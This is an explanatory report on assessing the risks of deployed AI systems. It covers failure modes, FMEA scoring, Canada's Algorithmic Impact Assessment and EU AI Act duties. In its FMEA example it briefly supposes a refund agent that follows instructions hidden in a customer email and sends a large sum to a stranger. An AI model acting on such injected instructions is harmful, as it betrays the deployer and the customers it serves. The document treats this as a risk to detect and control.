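# Risk assessment of deployed AI systems: data, actions, failure modes and malfunction detection

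## What a deployment risk assessment is and the four questions it answers

A deployment risk assessment is a documented review of one AI system in the setting where people use it. An organisation carries out the review before the system goes live and repeats it while the system runs. The review covers the whole installation, for example a customer-service assistant together with the mailbox it reads, the payment account it draws on and the staff who check its work. Much of the method comes from reliability engineering, which studies how and how often machines fail. Guidance specific to AI is newer. The main American framework dates from 2023, and the international standard on AI impact assessment dates from 2025.

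The provider is the organisation that builds or supplies the AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Operators are the people at the deployer who run the system. A company that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer. When the two are separate, each has information the other lacks. The provider knows how it trained and tested the model, while the deployer knows which customers write in, which databases the system can open and what harm a wrong answer would cause.

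### Testing a model and assessing a system

Most published test results describe models. A tester gives the model a fixed set of tasks with known answers and reports the share it gets right, which helps in choosing between models. Besides the model, a deployed system includes a prompt (the standing instructions that the deployer writes for the model), connections to documents and databases, tools through which it can act, and users who may or may not check its output. It also affects people who never use it, such as a customer whose complaint ends up in the wrong queue.

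These parts can produce a fault together even when each seems to work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date repair procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair is wrong.

The same model can also carry very different risks in different installations. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for approving AI agents, points out that one model can run either an assistant that only reads records or an agent that is allowed to change them. (An AI agent carries out tasks in several steps by using tools, for example to send mail or change a database.) The model's test score is the same in both deployments, so it is not enough to decide whether either one is justified.

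Average scores can also hide where a system fails. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, give the example of a system with 87% mean accuracy that may do routine work reliably but fail unpredictably on complex cases, where most of the risk lies. They also ran an experiment on an early-stage auditing agent with known defects in how its parts fitted together. They prepared 120 bundles of documents, planted errors in some of them, and ran the agent 220 times. In the monitoring data, the bundles with planted errors looked the same as the clean ones, because the defects between the parts masked everything else. A separate monitor that checked how the parts connected found the same gap on every run, which a test of the underlying model could not have done. The experiment covered only one system working on synthetic documents, so it doesn't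 show how common the problem is.

### The four questions

A deployment risk assessment should answer four questions:

1. What data does the system read, and where does it send data?
2. What actions can it take?
3. How does it fail, and whom does each failure affect?
4. How would its operators find out that it has degraded or stopped working?

An assessor can easily answer all four questions without committing to anything. The table gives two sets of answers for a retailer whose AI agent reads customers' mail, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The figures are illustrative.

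| Question | Vague answer | Checkable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | "It can access the customer information it needs." | It reads the support mailbox and the order history. It has no access to full card numbers. It sends the text of each mail to the provider's servers, and the provider deletes the text after 30 days. |
| Actions | "It handles routine refunds under human oversight." | It can issue one refund per order, up to €50, to the original card only. A supervisor approves anything larger. The payment service enforces these limits, and the agent cannot change them. |
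| Failures | "It may occasionally make mistakes." | It refuses a refund to an entitled customer because its prompt contains an old returns policy. The customer loses the price of the goods. |
| Detection | "We monitor performance continuously." | Each week two staff members decide 200 randomly chosen refusals again, without seeing the agent's reasons. If they find more than four errors, the support manager turns the agent off that day. |

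If any of the checkable answers were wrong, an outsider with access to the logs could prove it. The detection answer also makes it possible to estimate the detection delay, the time between the start of a fault and the moment the responsible organisation recognises it. Suppose the agent normally gets 1% of its refusals wrong and a fault raises this to 5%. A sample of 200 would then contain ten errors on average, and the chance of finding more than four is about 97%, provided the staff judge each case correctly. The first full weekly check would therefore almost certainly catch the fault, so the detection delay would be roughly one to two weeks. In a week without a fault, the same rule would have about a one in twenty chance of raising a false alarm. The retailer can decide whether those figures are acceptable, which it cannot do with a promise of continuous monitoring.

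Cuneo and colleagues write requirements in this form for a fictional bank whose assistant pays clients' bills. If someone changes the payee after the client has approved a payment, the system must reject the payment. If the connection times out after a payment has gone through, the system must check the bank's records and must not pay again. They also have the assessor mark the evidence for each capability as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. The last label is useful because owning a testing tool is no evidence that this agent has passed its tests. As they acknowledge, nobody has yet shown that their method improves deployment decisions, but an engineer could test the individual requirements.

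### Failure modes, silent failures and drift

The answer to the third question is a set of failure modes, which are specific ways a system can go wrong, described by what an observer would see. For example, "the agent tells a customer that the 30-day return period is 14 days" is a failure mode because someone can look for it in the logs and count how often it happens, whereas "hallucination" is too general.

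Some failures are easy to notice. If the payment service goes down, refunds stop and customers complain within the hour. In a silent failure, the system keeps producing normal-looking output and raises no alarm. The wrongful refusal in the table is silent because the customer gets a prompt, polite reply and every technical indicator stays normal.

A system can also begin to fail even if no one changes it. Drift is a change after deployment in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, that can make a system less accurate. If the retailer starts to sell furniture, the inputs drift because the agent receives mail about damaged deliveries, which it rarely saw before. If the retailer extends its return period, the mail stays the same but the correct reply to some of it changes. Software that monitors only the incoming mail would miss this second change. Pan and colleagues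 list several warning signs, including errors on sentinel cases, which are test cases with known answers that operators run through the live system at intervals. Operators must update those answers when the policy changes.

All such checks depend on ground truth, the correct answer to compare an output with. For a refund, a supervisor can establish it in a few minutes. In other cases it becomes known only months later or never, and Boston and colleagues note that the correctness of many AI agent outputs is a matter of professional judgement. Even the retailer can miss errors, because a customer who accepts a wrongful refusal doesn't complain. A clean incident record is therefore weak evidence that a system works. Cuneo and colleagues give it weight only if the organisation could have detected failures.

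### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard engineering procedure for working through failures before they happen. In *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, Barsalou (2022) traces it to a United States military standard from 1949. Ford brought it into car-making in the 1970s. FMEA starts from the components and works forward to the harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that fault tree analysis is instead organised around an unwanted top-level event.

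*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) gives a generic version in six steps. For the refund agent they would run as follows:

1. List the components and what each one has to do. Here these include the mail reader, the order lookup, the prompt with the returns policy, the model, the payment tool and the staff who review cases.
2. For each component, write down the ways in which it could fail to do its job.
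3. Find the causes of each failure mode, such as a prompt that nobody updated.
4. Trace the effects, first inside the system and then on customers and the business.
5. Rate each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how likely it is) and for difficulty of detection, where 10 means practically impossible to detect. Multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number.
6. Choose actions that reduce the risk. Teams then rate the failure mode again.

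Suppose the retailer does this at the design stage, before it has set any limit on refunds. One failure mode is a fraudulent payout, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in an email and sends a large sum to a stranger. The team scores this 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence, since fraudsters will try, and 2 for detection, since the bank flags large transfers at once. The other failure mode is the wrongful refusal.

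| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payout | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 |
| Wrongful refusal | 5 | 6 | 9 | 270 |

The wrongful refusal scores half as high on severity but still ranks far higher overall, because nobody would notice it. A team that looked only at severity might never have discussed it. The method is useful for AI systems mainly because it also counts how hard a failure is to notice, and these systems' wrong answers often look just like their right ones.

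The sixth step requires care about what counts as a control. The car industry's current handbook ranks technical controls above those that depend on people paying attention. According to a 2020 article in Quality Digest, human inspection cannot get a detection rating better than 6 under the handbook's tables for manufacturing processes. If the retailer applied that rule, its weekly review of 200 refusals would lower the detection rating from 9 to 6 and the risk priority number from 270 to 180. An automatic check that the policy in the prompt matches the published one would address the cause. If it lowered the occurrence rating to 3, the risk priority number would fall further, to 90.

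### The trouble with multiplying

These numbers look more exact than they are. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) objects that the ratings are ordinal, so they show order but the distances between them have no meaning. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplication needs a scale with equal steps and a true zero, such as weight or money.

Suppose the team in the refund example relabels the top of its severity scale as 30, because a loss that threatens the business seems far worse than anything below it. The levels keep their order, so the scale is as good an ordinal scale as before. But the fraudulent payout now scores 30 × 6 × 2 = 360 and ranks above the wrongful refusal, which scores 270, only because the label changed.

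Wheeler adds that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different products, and up to 24 combinations share the same one, so very different failures can get the same score. In an example from Barsalou, a threat to life with excellent detection (10, 6, 2) and a defect that customers barely notice, with very poor detection (2, 6, 10), both score 120.

Wheeler would keep the three ratings but, instead of multiplying them, would score each aspect from 1 to 5 and write the digits side by side, with severity first. The fraudulent payout might become 531 and the wrongful refusal 335, and sorting by this code always puts the more severe failure first. Wheeler harshly criticizes the risk priority number but is less critical of the exercise as a whole, and concedes in a reply to readers that before production "it beats the alternative of doing nothing".

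The car industry moved the same way. SAE International, an engineering standards body, played down cut-off values for the risk priority number in the 2009 edition of its FMEA standard. Ten years later, the American and German industry associations issued a joint handbook that replaced the number with a rating called Action Priority, as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) sets out. The team looks up its three ratings in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, to get a priority of High, Medium or Low. A High priority requires an action or a strong written justification for doing nothing. Medium should have one or the other, and Low requires neither. In Barsalou's example, the threat to life rates High and the barely noticeable defect rates Low. The fraudulent payout has the same three ratings as the threat to life, so it would rate High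 too.

This repairs the ranking but has a drawback for AI systems, because detection now counts least. The table even rates a deadly, undetectable failure Low if it cannot physically occur. That is reasonable for a part whose shape prevents anyone from fitting it backwards. Telling a model in a prompt never to do something doesn't guarantee that it won't, although withholding the permission can come close. For example, an agent without payment credentials cannot itself make a payment. A sensible compromise is to prioritize fixes by severity and to require a separate answer on detection for every failure mode, whatever its rank.

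Boston and colleagues adapted FMEA to the stream of warnings from a running agent. They sort findings into four severity levels, each with a fixed response. In their experiment, the rules sent 10,210 marginal findings to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people. This leaves people far fewer findings to review, but the benefit depends on the rules having put the right findings in the critical group.

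Another weakness of FMEA, Barsalou notes, is that it handles failures one at a time and tends to miss those that need several events together. The out-of-date repair procedure was one such failure. To address this, Pan and colleagues extend the analysis to the system's stored memory, the agent's conduct and the interfaces between components. In practice, the team adds rows for each handover, such as when a search result enters the model's prompt or a draft decision reaches a tired reviewer.

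### Frameworks, and when to repeat the assessment

Two general frameworks help organisations structure this work. The first is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (describe the context and who could be harmed), measure (test and monitor) and manage (act on the results). Among other things, it calls for tests under conditions similar to the deployment setting, monitoring in production, a way for affected people to report problems, and a means of switching the system off. NIST is revising the framework, and in August 2026 it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft method for designing tests to fit a particular use. The second framework, ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), concentrates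 on consequences for individuals and societies. It gives guidance on documenting a system's data, deployment environment, affected parties, failures and foreseeable misuse, and includes a template. Both frameworks are voluntary, unlike the European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems, and both leave the deployer to decide how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models. A team assessing an agent should therefore expect to add its own detail, particularly on actions.

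An assessment describes one configuration at one time. The law firm CMS's summary of the standard, *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, lists when to assess: at design, at deployment, and again when the intended use, users, operating environment or law changes significantly. Cuneo and colleagues add changes in the model, data, tools, scale and authority. Pan and colleagues are stricter and want every change to a prompt or workflow recorded and whatever it affects retested. The provider makes some of these changes, so the deployer needs an agreement to be told about them. Drift may occur without an identifiable event, so the deployer also needs scheduled reviews.

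A repeat assessment can reuse earlier results that still apply. If the retailer connects its agent to a second mailbox, it has to recheck the data the agent reads, the risk of hidden instructions in the new mail and the accuracy of the replies. Its tests of the €50 limit remain valid as long as nobody has changed the payment service.

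## Canada's mandatory questionnaire for automated government decisions

The NIST and ISO frameworks are voluntary, but Canada's federal government requires an assessment of systems that help decide people's cases. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. The required Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) is a questionnaire whose answers add up to a score. The score places the system on one of four levels, and the directive sets requirements for each level, including whether a human must make the final decision.

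### Who completes the assessment, and when

The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central agency that oversees the government's administrative rules. It applies to any system, tool or statistical model that a federal institution uses to make an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. Systems that only assist an official count too, so a model that sorts files for an officer can fall under the directive. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives examples of such administrative decisions, including eligibility for benefits, entry to Canada, public service hiring and drug approval.

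The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that uses the system is responsible for the questionnaire. The project team fills it in at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built. The department then publishes the final results on the government's Open Government Portal, in English and French. It must review them on a schedule and update them whenever the system's functions or scope change.

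The government has amended the directive three times. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the April 2023 amendments extended it to internal services and required departments to publish the assessment and peer review findings before launch. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the latest amendments, of 24 June 2025, strengthened transparency, senior officials' accountability, and testing and monitoring. They also added more detailed questions and more space for written explanations. Existing systems had to comply by 24 June 2026, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting NIST's framework to Canadian rules.

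### The questions and the score

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026. An earlier version had 51 and 34. Each question carries a weight, so the groups differ in how much they can add to the total.

| Group | Questions | Maximum points | Subject |
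|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, groups served, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, developer, who is accountable |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it learns during use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The decision that the system makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and how reversible they are |
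| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, accuracy and bias |
| **Risk total** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the team consulted, and at what stage |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy |
| **Mitigation total** | **41** | **77** | |

Most questions have a fixed set of answers to choose from. For example, a published Government of Canada form about employment insurance includes the question "What is motivating your team to introduce automation into this decision-making process?" The team ticked "Existing backlog of work or cases".

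The 2024 review contains further examples, but only as proposals. On data, it suggested "Does the system only consider input data and information relevant to the decision?" and on mitigation, "Will your team be regularly retraining the model or reviewing the rules?" It also suggested a question about which groups of clients the system would affect most. Another proposed item concerned "individuals being wrongfully included or overlooked by the system", with four possible answers from little impact to very high impact. This item comes closest to a question about failure modes, but a team could answer it without describing any.

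The risk answers add up to the raw impact score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score; otherwise, the raw score is unchanged. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. The duties in the table below come from the April 2023 text of the directive.

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Final decision | Staff training | Approval to operate |
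|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may decide alone | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone | Documentation on the system | None |
| III | 51–75% | High, ongoing and possibly hard to reverse | A human | Documentation and courses | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and permanent | A human | Documentation and recurring courses, with checks on completion | The Treasury Board |

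At Level II and above, departments must obtain a peer review from at least one qualified expert (at least two at Level IV) and tell clients in plain language that the decision involves an automated system. At every level, they must test the data and model for bias before launch, monitor outcomes on a schedule, consult their lawyers and tell clients how to challenge a decision.

### What the 15% deduction does

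A system with a raw score of 55% is at Level III. If its mitigation score is high enough for the 15% deduction, its final score is 55 × 0.85 = 46.75%, which is Level II. The directive then no longer requires a human to make the final decision, the deputy head to approve the system, or staff to take courses.

A single mitigation point can change a system's level. A system with a raw score low in Level III stays there if its mitigation answers earn 61 of 77 points (79%), but drops to Level II if they earn 62 (81%). The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and only when its raw score is not far above a boundary. For Level III, that means a raw score between 51% and about 59%.

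There is a reasonable case for such a reward, because mitigation takes time and money, and a department that can earn lighter duties has a reason to do the work early. Any system of levels also needs boundaries, and some projects will always fall just to one side of them.

The mitigation score is a total, so it doesn't show that the team has dealt with the particular risk that put the system at Level III. A team could score zero on consultations and still qualify, because the other mitigation questions offer 67 points and it needs only 62. Good privacy documents are a poor reason to remove the official who might have caught a wrong decision, since that decision would harm the person as much as before. The Secretariat itself states that carrying out the duties of a level does not lower the level, which is the sounder principle.

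Adding up the points causes another problem, similar to the one with multiplying FMEA ratings. Severe effects on people cannot by themselves bring a system to Level III. A system that scored the maximum on every impact question and on the decision question, and zero elsewhere, would have 60 of 169 points, or 36%, and would be rated Level II, though no real system would have exactly this profile. The data questions carry slightly more weight than the impact questions.

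Under the instructions, teams also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a team gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. For example, a project with 88 risk points scores 52% and is at Level III. If the team doesn't know the answers to questions that account for four of those points, the total falls to 84, just under 50%, and the project moves to Level II.

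A better rule would set the level from the raw score and count unknown risks as high until someone resolves them. It would also let some answers trigger a duty directly, such as requiring a human to make any decision that is hard to reverse, whatever the total score.

### Two published assessments

The assessment of the visa triage system at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) shows what a completed assessment contains. The system, which is at Level II, sorts visitor visa applications from outside Canada. IRCC released the assessment in January 2022 and last modified the record in January 2025, according to the Government of Canada's portal. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) analyses the assessment together with a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research body.

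The assessment is strongest on what the system can do. The system sorts applications by complexity and can approve the eligibility of routine ones. It cannot refuse anyone, and IRCC (2022) adds that it never recommends refusal. An officer still checks whether each applicant is admissible and makes the final decision. These are firm limits that an auditor could check against the logs.

The published answers are much less detailed about data. They show that the system uses personal information from several sources, but Das and colleagues found little on which features of an application the model uses or how it defines the complexity tiers. An outsider could not use these answers to draw a data-flow map (a record of what the system reads and where it sends data).

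The system can fail in at least two ways. It can approve the eligibility of someone who doesn't qualify, or it can put a simple application in a slow queue. IRCC rated the impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system only automates approvals. That reasoning covers wrongful refusals but not delays. The researchers also studied 3,227 posts from five online forums on Canadian immigration. In the small share about visitor visas, people worried about job offers that would expire and about parents who might miss a birth. One user reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390. Forum users are not a representative sample, and the posts do not show that the triage system caused these delays. But they show that a late decision can harm an applicant nearly as much as a refusal, so wrongful sorting is worth assessing as a failure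 mode.

Both faults could be silent failures, happening without IRCC noticing. The assessment mentions audit trails, change logs and a record of officers' overrides, and the peer review endorses retraining the model every three months. Frequent retraining keeps the model in line with recent decisions, but it doesn't reveal mistakes, because a model that learns from mistaken decisions will repeat them. Overrides are a better signal, but officers do not see the triage rules or the system's analysis, and they reopen the question of eligibility only if they come across information that affects it. This protects their independence, but a wrong approval can pass without an override. An applicant in the wrong queue has no way of knowing it. Many of the supporting documents are not public, so IRCC may have better checks than the published form shows, but the form alone does not contain enough information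 to estimate the detection delay.

One Level I assessment from the Government of Canada covers a model that helps staff work through employment insurance claims that may need recalculating. The federal AI register describes the model's task as "identifying cases where a recalculation will not result in any change". The obvious failure mode is that the model identifies a claim as one that won't change when a recalculation would have raised the payment. The claimant then loses money without receiving any decision that looks wrong.

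One safeguard in the assessment is that officers recalculate the claim if the client inquires about the file. But Level I does not require notice to clients, so a claimant may not know there is anything to ask about. It also does not require a peer review, in which an outside expert might have pointed out this problem.

This fault would be easy to measure, because an officer can find the correct result by recalculating the claim. If officers recalculated 300 randomly chosen claims that the model had marked as unchanged and found no differences, the department could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. Visa eligibility is harder to check this way because it depends partly on an officer's judgement.

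This system has a raw score of 30, while the employment insurance form with the backlog answer scored 27 and is at Level II. This is probably because the two teams used versions of the questionnaire with different maximum scores. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) describes how the Secretariat has repeatedly revised the questions and the scoring, so a published score is hard to interpret without the version and its maximum score.

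Neither weakness in detection breaks a clear rule, because the 2023 text of the directive requires departments to develop processes to monitor outcomes "on a scheduled basis" but sets no error rate, sample size or deadline for acting. The 2024 review proposed that departments also record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use them to find and correct faults. This would be an improvement, although claimants who never learn of an error would still not complain about it.

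### Departments assess themselves

The official responsible for the answers also runs the programme that would use the system, and a lower score means fewer duties. Even an honest team that believes in its project will tend to choose the milder of two defensible answers, and a few such choices can change the system's level if its score is near a boundary.

The directive's main protections against this are peer review and publication. Peer review can add a good deal that would not be clear from the questionnaire, as the National Research Council's report on visa triage did. The report disclosed that the model is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, and explained how the team trained and tested it. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain.

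But the review has gaps. The Council wrote it in 2018, before the directive existed and before IRCC extended the system to all visitor visa applications from abroad in 2022. According to the record for IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the review does not cover everything the directive requires. It also focused more on the modelling than on how officers decide. Under the 2024 proposals, reviewers would examine the assessment itself and its supporting documents, where they would be able to spot doubtful answers.

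The department's own answers set a system's level, and a Level I system needs no reviewer, so no outside expert has to confirm that Level I was correct. When a review is required, the department chooses the reviewer and may hire a contractor. To catch incorrect Level I ratings, the Secretariat could check a random sample of Level I assessments each year.

Publication lets outsiders find problems, as the visa study did. Its value depends on what the form contains, and only nine of the 65 risk questions in the visa assessment called for a long written answer. Departments sometimes have good reason to withhold details. In another immigration assessment, IRCC (2023) says it may keep its rules secret to protect the integrity of the immigration system, since applicants could tailor their files to them. In the same document, IRCC promises "regular monitoring and quality assurance" in general terms.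 It could publish how often its checks find errors without revealing any of its rules.

There is little public evidence on how well departments comply. One aim of the 2024 review was to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed two requirements that were not in the 2023 text: the assistant deputy minister would sign a report for each system before launch, and the Secretariat would publish a yearly summary.

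The federal AI register, which the government first published in November 2025, provides indirect evidence. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems in it, from 42 organisations. About 24% of the entries did not specify their data. Many listed no limits or possible errors, and few explained how staff learn to recognise a failure. These gaps suggest that departments rarely volunteer information about failure, but they do not prove that anyone broke the directive. The register is an early version that officials assembled from existing records, and 86% of the systems are for internal use, so many may not need an AIA.

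### The British alternative

The UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit uses open questions and a risk register instead of a score. A risk register is a running list of risks, usually with an owner, a response and a next review date for each.

In an entry for the employment insurance model, the team might write that the system can mark a claim as unchanged when the claimant is owed more, that the claimant probably won't notice, and that a named manager will have 300 claims marked unchanged recalculated every quarter. To write this, the team has to describe the failure and decide how to look for it. A low score on data cannot cancel out a severe effect on a claimant, because there is no total score. The team can add an entry when it discovers a new fault, without scoring the whole project again.

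This approach is weaker because a written answer has no automatic consequence. In Canada, a score of 51% means that a human must make the final decision, whatever the project team would prefer. With a register, an inadequate response is improved only if someone reads the entry, judges it inadequate and has the authority to insist on a better one. Registers are also harder to compare across departments. A team can leave out a risk that it hasn't thought of or would rather not discuss, so self-assessment is at least as serious a problem as it is in Canada.

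The two methods would work better together. Canada's levels could still set the minimum duties, while each AIA would include a short list of failure modes, giving the check that would reveal each one and the longest time it could go unnoticed.

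## The European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems

A Canadian department answers the whole questionnaire about its own system, but the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides the work between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider has to show that the system is fit for its stated purpose, and the deployer has to use it properly and monitor its performance. The Act covers companies as well as public bodies. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, and most of those duties will not apply until December 2027.

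A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that other EU law requires an outside body to check, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its intended use appears in Annex III, which includes hiring, school admissions, public benefits and credit scoring. The use determines the category, without a points score. A provider can argue that an Annex III system does only a minor preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but this exception never covers a system that profiles people, as credit scoring does.

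### What the provider must do

Article 9 requires a risk management process for the system's whole life. The provider:

1. identifies known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
2. estimates those risks, including under foreseeable misuse;
3. adds any risks that appear in data from systems already in use;
4. adopts measures against them.

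The provider must first reduce a risk through design, as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for what remains, and give deployers the information and training they need. It must also set metrics and thresholds, then test the system against them. A provider could use FMEA for this, but the Act prescribes neither a method nor an acceptable error rate. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reduce through design or technical information, so the provider's risk file probably won't mention, for example, that a bank gives its loan officers two minutes per application.

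Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace what went wrong. Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the intended purpose, the accuracy the deployer can expect, the circumstances that could lead to harm, the input data the system needs, and how to oversee the system and read its logs. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figure, so the provider has to justify one for the purpose it has declared.

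After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance, following a written plan. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. It must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did, and within these limits:

| Serious incident | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
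|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. All these periods start when someone becomes aware of the incident, and the Act sets no limit on how long detection can take, so a fault could run unnoticed for 14 months and the provider could still report it on time.

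For most Annex III systems, including credit scoring, the provider itself certifies that it has met the requirements. As in Canada, the organisation making the assessment benefits from a favourable result.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 covers daily use. The deployer must:

- follow the instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
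- make sure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls that data;
- monitor the system and pass relevant information to the provider;
- suspend use, and inform the provider and the regulator, if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

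Suspension is the most powerful of these duties, but it depends on monitoring. The Act does not state how often the deployer should check the system or which results should lead it to suspend its use. The retailer's rule for turning off its refund agent goes further than Article 26 requires.

Fewer organisations have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). *Article 27*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the original text, requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to complete one before they deploy an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure. Every deployer must complete one for credit scoring and for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A private employer that provides no public services does not need a FRIA to screen job applicants with AI, even though Annex III covers hiring.

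The assessment must contain:

1. a description of the process in which the deployer will use the system;
2. the period and frequency of use;
3. the categories of people and groups whom the use is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking the provider's information into account;
5. a description of how human oversight will work;
6. the measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint procedures.

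The fourth item comes close to requiring a list of failure modes, although a deployer could write only "risk of discrimination". None of the six items requires the deployer to explain how it would find out that the system had degraded. The deployer sends the results to the regulator and updates them when any element changes. A private deployer doesn't have to publish the results, so outside researchers could not examine a bank's FRIA as they did Canada's visa assessment.

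The AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI regulation, has drafted a questionnaire template that follows these items. The Commission published the draft on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It has also invited deployers to try the template on their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and an automated version will follow.

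Unofficial methods already exist. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) is a note advising EU-funded researchers, which the Commission published but does not treat as official guidance. Its method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). This avoids the offsetting that Canada's total score allows. The Catalan data protection authority has released a free desktop program that also uses four levels of risk for each right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

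### How the data protection impact assessment helps

The FRIA does not cover where the system gets its data or where it sends it. An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers much of this. Its Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article lists extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects as one such case. The controller carries out the DPIA. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, such as the bank in a loan decision.

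A DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out safeguards. To do this properly, the bank has to name its sources, the recipients, the legal basis and the retention periods, which gives it most of the information for a data-flow map. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from a Catalan network of data protection officers, shows the level of detail involved, with separate headings for data transfers, minimisation, storage limits, accuracy and the lawfulness of using personal data to train AI.

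A DPIA covers only personal data. A scoring system might also read a table of regional unemployment rates, and an out-of-date table could distort thousands of scores without raising a privacy issue. The DPIA also describes the processing the bank intends, so an assessor should compare it with the system's access permissions and connection logs, which show what the system actually reads and sends.

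### Which duties apply in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for Annex III systems were due to start. It postponed those duties by 16 months and the duties for high-risk products by a year.

| Duty | Who | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DPIA (GDPR, Article 35) | Controller, usually the deployer | In force since May 2018 |
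| Measures to support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Both | In force since February 2025, in a milder form since July 2026 |
| Monitoring after sale and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Provider | In force on paper since 2 August 2026, with little practical effect yet |
| Risk management, logging, instructions, accuracy (Articles 9, 12, 13 and 15) | Provider | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products |
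| Oversight, input data, monitoring, suspension, log retention (Article 26) | Deployer | Postponed to the same two dates |
| FRIA (Article 27) | Certain deployers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

The Omnibus postponed only three sections of the Act's third chapter. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, so they keep the general starting date of 2 August 2026, which appears in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A regulator would probably find it hard to enforce either article before December 2027.

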